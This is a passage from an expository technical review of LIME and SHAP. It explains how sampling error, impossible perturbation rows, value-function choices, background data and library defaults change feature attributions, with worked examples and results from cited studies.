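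Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, observed this on a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 features. Over 100 runs with 1,000 perturbations each, only three features appeared in the top five every time. They measured agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. In a separate set of 20 runs, the average index was 0.61 for the top feature but 1.0 for the top two, so the same two features always ranked highest but their order varied between runs.

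When LIME selects features with LASSO, swapping one feature for another can change which features it selects later. LASSO adds features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with the linear model's remaining error, which depends on the features already chosen.

### Impossible rows

LIME draws each feature separately. Gruber points out that this discards all correlation between features, so some perturbations could not exist in reality. For example, if a table contains age and years of work experience, each split into four equally likely bins, one perturbation in 16 combines an age from the youngest quarter with experience from the highest quarter. LIME may therefore query the model about a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience.

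The model's outputs for such rows can decide the explanation. Suppose each feature has only two bins, and every real person is either young and inexperienced (output 0) or old and experienced (output 1). The training data don't determine the outputs for the mixed cases. Let the output be $a$ for an old, inexperienced person and $b$ for a young, experienced one. For a person who is old and experienced, LIME with a very wide kernel returns

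$$\beta_{\text{age}}=\frac{1+a-b}{2},\qquad \beta_{\text{experience}}=\frac{1+b-a}{2}.$$

The coefficients always add up to 1, and the model's outputs for people who do not exist determine how that total is split between age and experience. The whole total goes to age when $a=1$ and $b=0$, and to experience when $a=0$ and $b=1$, even though these two models give the same output for every real person.

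One could defend this result, because the models do compute different functions and LIME reveals the difference. That is useful to a developer who wants to know what the model has learned, but less useful to someone who only applies the model to real people. Gruber did not come across such a distorted explanation in practice, and attributes this to models behaving smoothly where data are sparse. *Green LIME* describes how a developer can deliberately abuse LIME by building a model that discriminates against real people but recognises unrealistic rows and gives unbiased outputs for them.

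### Repairs that target the sampling error

Knab and colleagues list 48 variants of LIME in their survey, and about two-thirds of them change how LIME generates samples. They found no available code for half of the variants they covered, and many papers compare their variant only with standard LIME. We therefore can't tell from the reported gains which variant is best.

The simplest measure is to run LIME several times and compare the results. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) propose two indices for this, both from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index is based on how often the 95 per cent confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap between runs. They tested the indices on a credit model, with ten runs that took about ten seconds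 on a laptop. Both indices were high for one choice of kernel width and ridge penalty, and low for a poor choice.

The second index can be high even when the coefficients vary a lot, because noisy coefficients have wide confidence intervals, which overlap just as often as narrow ones. If the intervals are accurate and equally wide, two of them fail to overlap only about 0.6 per cent of the time, whatever the number of draws. Visani and colleagues also caution that stable explanations may still match the model poorly.

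S-LIME chooses the number of samples automatically. Whenever LASSO is about to add a feature, the program tests whether LASSO would probably choose the same feature again with fresh samples. If not, it estimates how many samples would make the choice stable and starts again with that number. A cap stops the program from running indefinitely when two features are equally important.

For the breast tumour model, S-LIME raised the average Jaccard index for the top five features from 0.59 to 0.85. The researchers also used both methods to explain a neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records, with 600 inputs per patient. For two patients, the indices for the top one to five features ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 with LIME and from 0.78 to 1.0 with S-LIME. But LIME used 1,000 perturbations, while S-LIME could use up to 100,000, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of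 extra computing.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, reduce the sampling error without more draws. They show an image for which two LIME runs with 16,384 perturbations each had a Jaccard index below 0.4. They attribute this to LIME drawing most perturbations far from the image and then giving them almost no weight. In their analysis, each missing patch multiplies the weight by $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. With 20 patches and LIME's default width of 0.25 for images, a perturbation missing half the patches has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. The ridge penalty then dominates the fit, as it does for tables when the kernel is very narrow.

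GLIME-Binomial, a version of LIME, builds the weights into the sampling. It keeps each patch independently with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which plays the role of $q$ in the two-feature table example, and weights all perturbations equally. With a rescaled penalty, it estimates the same quantity as ordinary LIME. With 20 patches and a width of $\sigma = 0.5$, about 5,000 of 16,384 draws lack at least one patch, and most of these lack only one or two. In the same number of draws, ordinary LIME would produce on average 0.3 with at most one patch missing.

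The formula also shows that efficient sampling cannot make up for a bad width. At a width of 0.25, fewer than one draw in 400,000 is missing even one patch, so two runs would almost certainly agree, but only because neither altered the image.

BayLIME, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, developed for cases where queries are expensive, combines the sampled estimate with prior knowledge. Their example is a network that recognises a Bernese mountain dog. A limit of 20 seconds allowed only about 100 perturbations, and three runs gave noticeably different explanations. In a simplified case with one feature, BayLIME returns

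$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\hat\beta,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate and $\hat\beta$ the estimate from $n$ draws. $\lambda$ expresses confidence in the prior, $w$ is the weight of each draw, and $\alpha$ is the precision of the data.

If the prior and the estimate from the samples get equal weight, the random variation halves, but the explanation moves halfway toward the prior. The prior may come from explanations of similar inputs or from another explainer, whose own hidden choices then affect the result. Zhao and colleagues report better consistency than LIME, less sensitivity to the kernel width, and higher fidelity than LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method for images.

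### Repairs that move the samples

*Green LIME* replaces most of the randomness with a method from experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans measurements to get the most information from each. To fit a straight line in one feature, the best plan puts half the draws at a point below the row's value and half at a point equally far above it. The researchers add a little noise to these positions because querying the model twice at the same point gives no new information.

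They tested this on a curve with one feature, with ten draws per explanation and 100 runs at each of 11 points. The average error was up to about a fifth lower than LIME's at ten of the points, but higher at the last one, at the edge of the data. The test gives little evidence about tables with many features.

The design is optimal if the model is nearly linear within the neighbourhood. If the model is curved there, moving the draws changes the slope being estimated. For $f(x)=x^3$ at $x_0=0$, draws spread evenly between −1 and 1 give a slope of 0.6, while draws at the two ends give a slope of 1.

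*Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2021) introduces UnRAvEL, which picks each new perturbation by balancing closeness to the row against uncertainty about the model's output. The search narrows as it proceeds, so the number of draws also affects where they fall, and a larger sample describes a smaller neighbourhood. Saini and Prasad report more stable explanations than those of LIME and BayLIME.

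*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) also samples at the decision boundary. It first draws 150 points close to the row. For each point, an adversarial attack finds a small change that flips the model's label, and a second attack flips it back. The two resulting points lie on opposite sides of the boundary. *ABLE* then fits a logistic regression to all the pairs and uses it as the surrogate.

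The researchers tested four versions of ABLE, which use different attacks, on 18 neural networks trained on six datasets. The best version averaged an $R^2$ of 0.906, against 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. However, they tested each method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's points lay within a radius of 0.2, where a model is easier to approximate than across the wider region LIME samples, so part of the gap may come from the test points.

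To test stability, they added slight noise to the row and compared the top five features before and after. The average Jaccard index was between 0.901 and 0.932 for the four versions, compared with 0.878 for LIME and 0.903 for GLIME, so the improvement here is modest. The fastest version fits its surrogate to 300 points, while LIME typically uses 5,000, and takes about as long as LIME on two of the three network types. But it needs the model's gradients, which an outside user often can't obtain. The version that works from outputs alone takes two to four seconds per explanation and has an average $R^2$ of 0.831.

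### Whether more samples are enough

People often recommend more samples as the cure for LIME's instability, and for sampling error the advice is right. In Gruber's experiments on house prices and bicycle rentals, the variation between runs fell clearly as the sample size grew, for every way of drawing the samples. The fever model shows the limits of this cure:

| Temperatures drawn | Target slope | Typical error, 100 draws | Typical error, 10,000 draws |
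|---|---|---|---|
| 36.5 to 37.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 37 to 39 | 0.75 | 0.027 | 0.0027 |
| 37.5 to 38.5 | 1.5 | 0.055 | 0.0055 |

Drawing more samples does not bring the three slopes together, just as it did not for the lines fitted to $x^2$. The line fitted on the interval around the patient has no sampling error, so it would score perfectly on any test that compares repeated runs, even though it attributes nothing to the only feature the model uses.

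Drawing more samples can make an explanation less accurate at the row being explained. *Green LIME* reports that the error grew with the sample size at some points on its test curve, and attributes this to badly chosen neighbourhoods. LIME always includes the explained row among its samples, and in a small sample this point pulls the fitted line toward the model's actual output. As the sample grows, the pull weakens and the line approaches the one that unlimited samples would give, which describes the row less well.

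## SHAP: what it means for a feature to be missing

Like LIME, SHAP queries the model on altered copies of a row, but it keeps some features and treats the others as missing. Most models cannot compute an output from an incomplete row, so SHAP fills the gaps with other values and averages the outputs. The choice of where to sample those values can determine whether a feature gets half of the credit or none.

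### The Shapley value and its value function

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payout. Let $v(S)$ be the payout that a coalition $S$ would earn without the other players. If the $d$ features form the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big).$$

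The bracket is what feature $j$ adds when it joins the coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. With two features, each comes first in half of the orders, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big(v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big)+\tfrac12\big(v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big).$$

This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.
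- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the attributions for each game.

Researchers often justify SHAP by this uniqueness. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) objects that the axioms constrain the value function $v$, not the model $f$, and don't specify how to construct $v$ from $f$. For instance, the dummy axiom guarantees zero attribution to a feature that adds nothing to $v$, but a feature that the model never uses may still add something to $v$. The paper lists published methods that all use Shapley's formula but give very different attributions.

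In SHAP, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. There are three common ways to compute it. Below, $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the random values of the missing features.

- The interventional value function, $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$, takes the missing values from rows of the background data, whatever those rows contain for the known features. Some papers call it marginal.
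- The conditional value function, $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, averages the output over rows that agree with the explained row on the known features. Some papers call it observational.
- The path-dependent value function exists only for decision trees. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that the row would take. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went down each.

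### One row, three explanations

Suppose a table has two yes/no features that are always equal, as when a database stores the same answer in two columns. Each is 1 in half the rows. The model returns the first feature, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and never uses the second. We want to explain its output of 1 for the row $(1,1)$.

| Choice | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
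|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, whole table as background | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional, only $(1,1)$ rows as background | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interventional and conditional results for the whole table differ only because they use different values for $v(\{2\})$, the expected output when only $x_2$ is known. The interventional calculation keeps $x_2=1$ and draws $x_1$ from the whole table, so $x_1$ is 0 half the time. The conditional calculation uses only rows with $x_2=1$, where $x_1$ is always 1. When the background contains only $(1,1)$ rows, the explained output equals the average output, so there is no difference to divide among the features. All three results satisfy all four axioms, and none has sampling error.

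The conditional choice gives half of the credit to a feature that the model ignores. The interventional choice avoids this, but only by querying the model on the rows $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which never occur. That does no harm here because the model ignores $x_2$. Now take any model that gives the same outputs on the real rows, and let its output be $a$ for $(1,0)$ and $b$ for $(0,1)$. The interventional attributions are then

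$$\phi_1=\frac{1+a-b}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{1+b-a}{4}.$$

As with LIME's coefficients for age and experience, the model's outputs on impossible rows determine how the interventional attributions divide a fixed total between the features. The conditional attributions stay at 0.25 each for every $a$ and $b$, so they are the same for a model that reads only $x_1$ as for one that reads only $x_2$. The interventional attributions differ between these two models, but they depend on model behaviour that no training row tested.

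### The causal case for the interventional choice

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with the conditional value function. Because conditional averages are hard to estimate, their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, assumes that the features are independent, which would make the conditional and interventional value functions equal. In practice, KernelSHAP computes the interventional one. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that this supposed approximation was the right quantity from the start and warn other researchers against "improving" it.

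Their argument separates the true features of a person or object from the numbers that somebody feeds into the program. Whatever causes what in the outside world, the inputs of a program cause its output. To measure the effect of an input, one sets it by hand and leaves the other inputs as they would have been. Observing $x_2=1$ in the table tells us that $x_1$ is also 1, but typing a 1 into the second field does not change the first. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where $do$ marks a value set by hand,

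$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. It draws all the missing features from the same row, which preserves the dependence among them but removes their dependence on the known features.

Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models numerically. They took the correct attribution to be a feature's coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. SHAP's kernel explainer came closer to this standard than a program for conditional attributions did, on both simulated data and smartphone motion data. These tests add little to the argument because the interventional choice gives exactly this standard for a linear model.

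Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, takes the argument further. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the conditional attribution is

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2).$$

If the model ignores the first feature, so that $\beta_1=0$, that feature still receives an attribution of $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. Rozenfeld shows that with two features, the conditional attributions are the average of those obtained by assuming that the first feature drives the second and those obtained by assuming the reverse. In the table of equal features, $x_1$ receives all 0.5 under the first assumption and $x_2$ receives it all under the second, which averages to 0.25 each. Since the data support neither assumption, Rozenfeld concludes that making the conditional choice means mistaking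 correlation for causation.

This is a good objection to reading a conditional attribution as the feature's effect on the output. It is weaker if the attribution is supposed to measure information, because someone who learns only that $x_2=1$ can predict the output perfectly without assuming anything about causes.

In the formula with $a$ and $b$, the outputs on impossible rows, such as one for a person under 16 with a driving licence, entirely determine the split between the features. Rozenfeld regards such rows as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation that one can often reduce. But more data from the same source would not help here, because it would contain no impossible rows.

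### Estimating the conditional version

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept Lundberg and Lee's definition and set out to estimate it properly. They point out that real features are rarely independent. Two of their methods assume a form for the dependence, such as a joint normal distribution. Another makes no such assumption and weights each training row by how close it is to the explained row on the known features:

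$$w=e^{-D^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ plays the part of LIME's kernel width. As $\sigma$ grows, all rows count equally and the method turns into KernelSHAP. A user who opts for conditional attributions thus has another setting to choose, which moves the result between the two sides of the dispute.

Aas and colleagues simulated three normally distributed features and a linear model, and KernelSHAP did worse than every alternative once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. They measured error against the true conditional values, so their result shows that KernelSHAP estimates those values poorly. It doesn't show that a user should want conditional values. Similarly, the tests by Janzing and colleagues treat marginal values as the correct answer, so they don't show that a user should want those.

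Without smoothing or an assumed distribution, the conditional choice can give every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a row whose every value is unique in its column, as is common with precise measurements. No other row matches it on any feature, so whichever feature joins first moves $v$ all the way from the average output to the row's own output, and the rest add nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so averaging over all orders gives them equal attributions. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this.

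Treating nearby values as equal requires deciding how near they must be. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on records of 442 patients, and got different attributions, with no clear reason to prefer either. The model used only three of the ten available features, yet the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven.

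### Whether the two choices answer different questions

Each side can point to a fault in the other's choice. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) treats such difficulties as a reason to doubt Shapley-based explanations in general. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) replies that both choices make sense for different purposes. Interventional attributions describe the model, while conditional ones describe relationships in the data that the model has picked up.

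Their example for the first purpose is an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional and by conditional attribution. They then set the top features in each ranking to their average values, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. They explain that this follows mathematically, because in a linear model a feature's interventional attribution is the change produced by setting that feature to its average. The example still shows how much less applicants would reduce their predicted risk by following the conditional ranking, which can include features that the model doesn't use.

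For the second purpose, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking at every position in the list. This is better evidence than a comparison with either definition, because the researchers knew which genes produced the response. They could also spread the credit by replacing the sparse model with one that shares weight among correlated genes, and the interventional attributions then reflected the shared weight.

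The conditional choice also makes an explanation depend on which features the user includes in it. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features of 25,535 participants in an American health survey. They then added body mass index, which the model does not use, to the list of features to explain. It received credit because it correlates with the four features the model does use, and the attributions of those four shrank, even though the model had not changed.

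They see this as useful for detecting bias, because a model without access to a sensitive feature may rely on it indirectly through other features. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a case in which it partly hides bias instead. A model recommends applicants to a moving company if and only if they are men. In the data, 90 per cent of applicants are men, and all good lifters are men. For a man who is a good lifter, the conditional attributions are 0.05 for being male and 0.05 for lifting, which makes the model look only half as dependent on sex as it is. The interventional attributions are 0.10 and 0. An auditor looking for a forbidden rule inside the model therefore needs the interventional figures, but these can't reveal indirect use of a feature the model never receives, because they always give such a feature zero.

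Another option is to use knowledge about real-world causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) lets a change in one feature carry over to the features it influences. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ in the table of equal features, setting $x_2$ to 1 makes $x_1$ equal to 1 as well, and each feature gets 0.25. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or if something else causes both, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the attributions are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The unused feature, $x_2$, gets credit only when it affects the output through $x_1$. The user has to supply the causal structure, which can't be inferred from the table alone.

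### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Two papers from February 2026 differ on which definition has become standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* says the marginal definition now dominates recent research and is used by the most common software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional definition standard and leaves out the marginal one. Both say that Lundberg and Lee started from the conditional definition.

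Even the names vary between papers. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" only for draws that follow the causal structure of the data, as in the method of Heskes and colleagues. It uses "random baseline" for what Janzing and colleagues call interventional. A reader who sees "interventional SHAP" therefore needs the formula to know what the numbers mean.

Much of the recent technical work concerns the conditional version, which is harder to compute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the disadvantage of this version as the need to model complicated conditional averages. The paper on tabular foundation models estimates these averages with large pretrained models for tables, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops a statistical estimator for them. Better estimates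 remove one practical objection to the conditional choice, but they do not affect the argument about the unused feature, because the 0.25 in the two-feature example is already exact.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to combine the two versions, so that an explanation covers both the model and the dependencies between features. Sarpong and Commey favor neither version in their survey, but they call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution and want researchers to report it.

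### The comparison group

Anyone who uses the interventional approach still has to choose the background data. Merrick and Taly prove that an interventional attribution is the average of attributions that each compare the explained row with a single background row. In the two-feature example, a comparison with $(0,0)$ gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1, because changing $x_1$ accounts for the whole difference in output. A comparison with $(1,1)$ gives 0. The table contains equal numbers of both rows, so the average is 0.5. If 90 per cent of the background rows were $(1,1)$, the attribution would be 0.1.

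Merrick and Taly conclude that users should choose the comparison group deliberately, to suit their question. A student who gets a B+ and asks why it wasn't an A− needs a comparison with the work that got an A−, not with the whole class. They tested the idea on a model of loan defaults, which gave a high-income applicant a predicted risk of 0.28, too high for approval:

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
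|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The refused applicant's debt ratio, credit score and income are unremarkable compared with those of all applicants, but they count against the applicant when compared with those of people who got a loan. Someone who saw only the first column would wrongly conclude that these three features played no part in the refusal.

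A poorly chosen background group can also make one feature dominate the explanation. Merrick and Taly explained a low score from a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With the dataset as background, the largest attribution was −0.10, for marital status, and capital gains received −0.03. When they instead drew each feature's values uniformly from its full range, capital gains received −0.79 and no other attribution exceeded 0.04 in size. More than 90 per cent of the people in the data have no capital gains, but a uniform draw almost never produces a zero, so the second explanation compared an ordinary person with a population made up almost entirely of people with capital gains.

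Averaging over a mixed group of background rows can also hide a feature's effect. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals for a prediction of 210, yet it had the largest attribution in over 60 per cent of the comparisons with single rows. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, so the attributions largely cancelled. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of the attributions before relying on the mean, or grouping background rows that lead to similar attributions.

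Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline row. They prove that, for a given baseline, the Shapley method is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms stated for the model itself, including one that gives unused features zero credit. This closes the gap between $v$ and $f$, but the user still has to choose the baseline. For a refused loan, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that only changeable features receive credit. They acknowledge that sometimes no single baseline stands out, in which case one can average over several.

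Shortcuts that save computing time may change the comparison group too. For larger problems, the documentation of SHAP's kernel explainer suggests replacing the background data with a single reference value or a summary made by k-means, which groups similar rows. Suppose a model multiplies the two equal features, so that its output for $(1,1)$ is again 1. With the whole table as background, each feature gets 0.25. With the average row, $(0.5,0.5)$, each gets 0.375, because the model outputs 0.25 for that row but averages 0.5 over the real rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background distribution as part of the quantity SHAP estimates. Drawing background rows at random also adds sampling error.

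### Tree paths and the library's default

Users don't need background data to explain models built from decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm that uses the training counts stored in the trees. The popular tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM adopted it. The paper presents its results as the only consistent attributions, but they depend on the path-dependent value function. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked which distribution of features the method assumed, Lundberg answered that it was "the distribution generated by the tree".

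The result can therefore depend on how a tree arrives at its outputs. Add a few exceptions to the table of equal features, so that 1,000 training rows consist of 495 copies each of $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and five copies each of $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. One tree splits once, on $x_1$. Another splits on $x_2$ first and then on $x_1$ in both branches. Both trees return $x_1$ for every possible input, so they are the same function. For the row $(1,1)$, the value functions give the following attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$:

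| Value function | Tree that splits on $x_1$ only | Tree that splits on $x_2$, then $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.255 and 0.245 | 0.255 and 0.245 |
| Path-dependent | 0.5 and 0 | 0.255 and 0.245 |

In the larger tree, knowing $x_2$ sends the calculation down a branch in which 99 per cent of the training rows have $x_1=1$. The smaller tree has no split on $x_2$, so knowing $x_2$ makes no difference. The path-dependent result matches the interventional one for the small tree and the conditional one for the large tree, but in general it need not match either. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues show this in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023). They constructed two trees that compute the same function and fit the data about equally well, but TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first for each tree over a substantial part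 of the data. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes the fault to an implicit assumption that the features at the splits are independent of the remaining ones. The path-dependent and interventional results agree if all features are independent.

Users of the SHAP library may never notice this choice. The tree explainer's `feature_perturbation` setting defaults to `"auto"`, which computes interventional attributions if the user supplies background data and path-dependent ones otherwise. Leaving out the background data, which is optional, therefore changes which quantity the explainer computes. Users may be tempted to leave it out because the running time of the interventional version grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000. Users who want attributions in units of probability have to use the interventional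 version, because the path-dependent one does not support them.

The `"auto"` setting was added in version 0.47. The default before that was `"interventional"`, and according to the documentation, a future version will raise an error if someone requests `"interventional"` without background data. To identify the value function behind a set of tree attributions, a reader therefore needs to know the setting and whether the analyst supplied background data. For interventional attributions, the reader also needs to know which rows that data contained.

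## SHAP on a refused loan: repeated runs and software defaults

Even after an analyst has chosen interventional attributions and a background table, SHAP can give a refused applicant different reasons on different runs. Hwang and colleagues trained a neural network on the German Credit dataset to sort loan applicants into good and bad risks. The network gave one applicant a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk, and the researchers explained this output several times with KernelSHAP, SHAP's general-purpose algorithm. In one run, the three features with the largest attributions were the credit amount, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

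Over five runs, the six features shared the top three places as follows:

| Feature | Median attribution | Lowest to highest | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
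| Length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

SHAP gave the number of existing credits a value of about 0.004 in at least three runs and 0.084 in another. A lender that ran the program only once could have told the applicant that existing credits were a main reason for the refusal, or left them out, depending on the run.

This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the test set, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

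### KernelSHAP's estimator

The Shapley formula needs the average output $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$. With 16 features there are 65,536 coalitions, so a background of 100 rows would require about 6.5 million queries for one applicant. KernelSHAP tries a limited number of coalitions and fits a linear function to the results. It chooses the attributions $\phi_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big)^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)},$$

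where $d$ is the number of features, $s$ is the number of features in $S$, and $\phi_0$ is the average output when every feature is missing. If the sum covers every coalition, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit has to match both exactly. This makes the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output. In a demonstration notebook, SHAP uses a weight of 10,000 instead of infinity. The other weights vary widely with coalition size. With 16 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.0625, about 3,400 times the weight of a coalition of eight.

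Sampling either the coalitions or the background rows can cause error. The earlier model that multiplies two features that are always equal shows how this happens with coalitions. For the row $(1,1)$, the average output is 0.5 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when one is known and 1 when both are, so each feature should receive 0.25. A run that sampled only the coalition $\{1\}$ would return 0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. A run that sampled only $\{2\}$ would return the reverse. A real program would evaluate both coalitions here, but it can't evaluate them all with 16 features.

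Several researchers have improved how KernelSHAP picks coalitions. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) pairs each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. In the two-feature example, $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ are complements, so one pair gives the exact answer. The R package *kernelshap* evaluates the most heavily weighted coalitions exactly and samples from the rest until the estimates converge.

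Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter instead sample coalitions by their leverage scores, which measure how much a single observation can influence a regression. A coalition of $s$ features has a leverage score of $1/\binom{d}{s}$, so every coalition size is equally likely to be drawn. With 16 features, the 32 coalitions of one or 15 features get 13 per cent of the draws, compared with 32 per cent when sampling by the weights $w(S)$.

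None of these methods reduces the error from the background rows. As with LIME's samples, this error falls with the square root of the number of rows. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* proposes compress then explain, a method that selects rows that together resemble the full table. It measures resemblance by the maximum mean discrepancy, which takes each function in a certain class of smooth functions, compares its average over the selected rows with its average over the full table, and reports the largest difference. Under the paper's assumptions, the error in $v(S)$ is at most this discrepancy times the model's largest output. In tests on more than 50 datasets, the method often matched the accuracy of randomly chosen rows while using a half to a third as many.

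### Five runs per person

To find out how common such disagreements are, Hwang and colleagues used four datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, a simple neural network and the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables also used in the opening example. They explained the model's prediction for each person in a test set five times, using 100 background rows and a different random seed for the background each time, which gave ten pairs of runs per person. They chose the rows at random, by compression, by k-means clustering, or in equal numbers from five ranges of the model's predictions.

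They compared each pair of runs in three ways. The first was Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between attributions. The second was the Jaccard distance between the two runs' sets of top three features, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index. The third was rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings and gives more weight to the highest-ranked features.

They judged whether a disagreement was large by comparing it with the disagreement between random explanations. For distances, they divided a total attribution of 0.4 randomly among the features and calculated the typical distance between two divisions. For rankings, they made random changes to a shared ranking and measured how much the resulting rankings disagreed. They repeated this over a range of settings and used the lowest level of disagreement as the threshold.

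For the FT-Transformer, these shares of run pairs disagreed:

| Dataset | People | Features | Different top three, random rows | Different leading feature, random rows | Different leading feature, compressed rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 32.0% |

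The runs disagreed most on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers, 6.7 per cent of whom fell seriously behind on payments. With random rows, the five runs failed to agree on a leading feature for 67.7 per cent of the people tested. With compressed rows, the figure was still 62.0 per cent. On the two smallest datasets, compressed rows did slightly worse than random ones, but the test sets contained only 198 and 79 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

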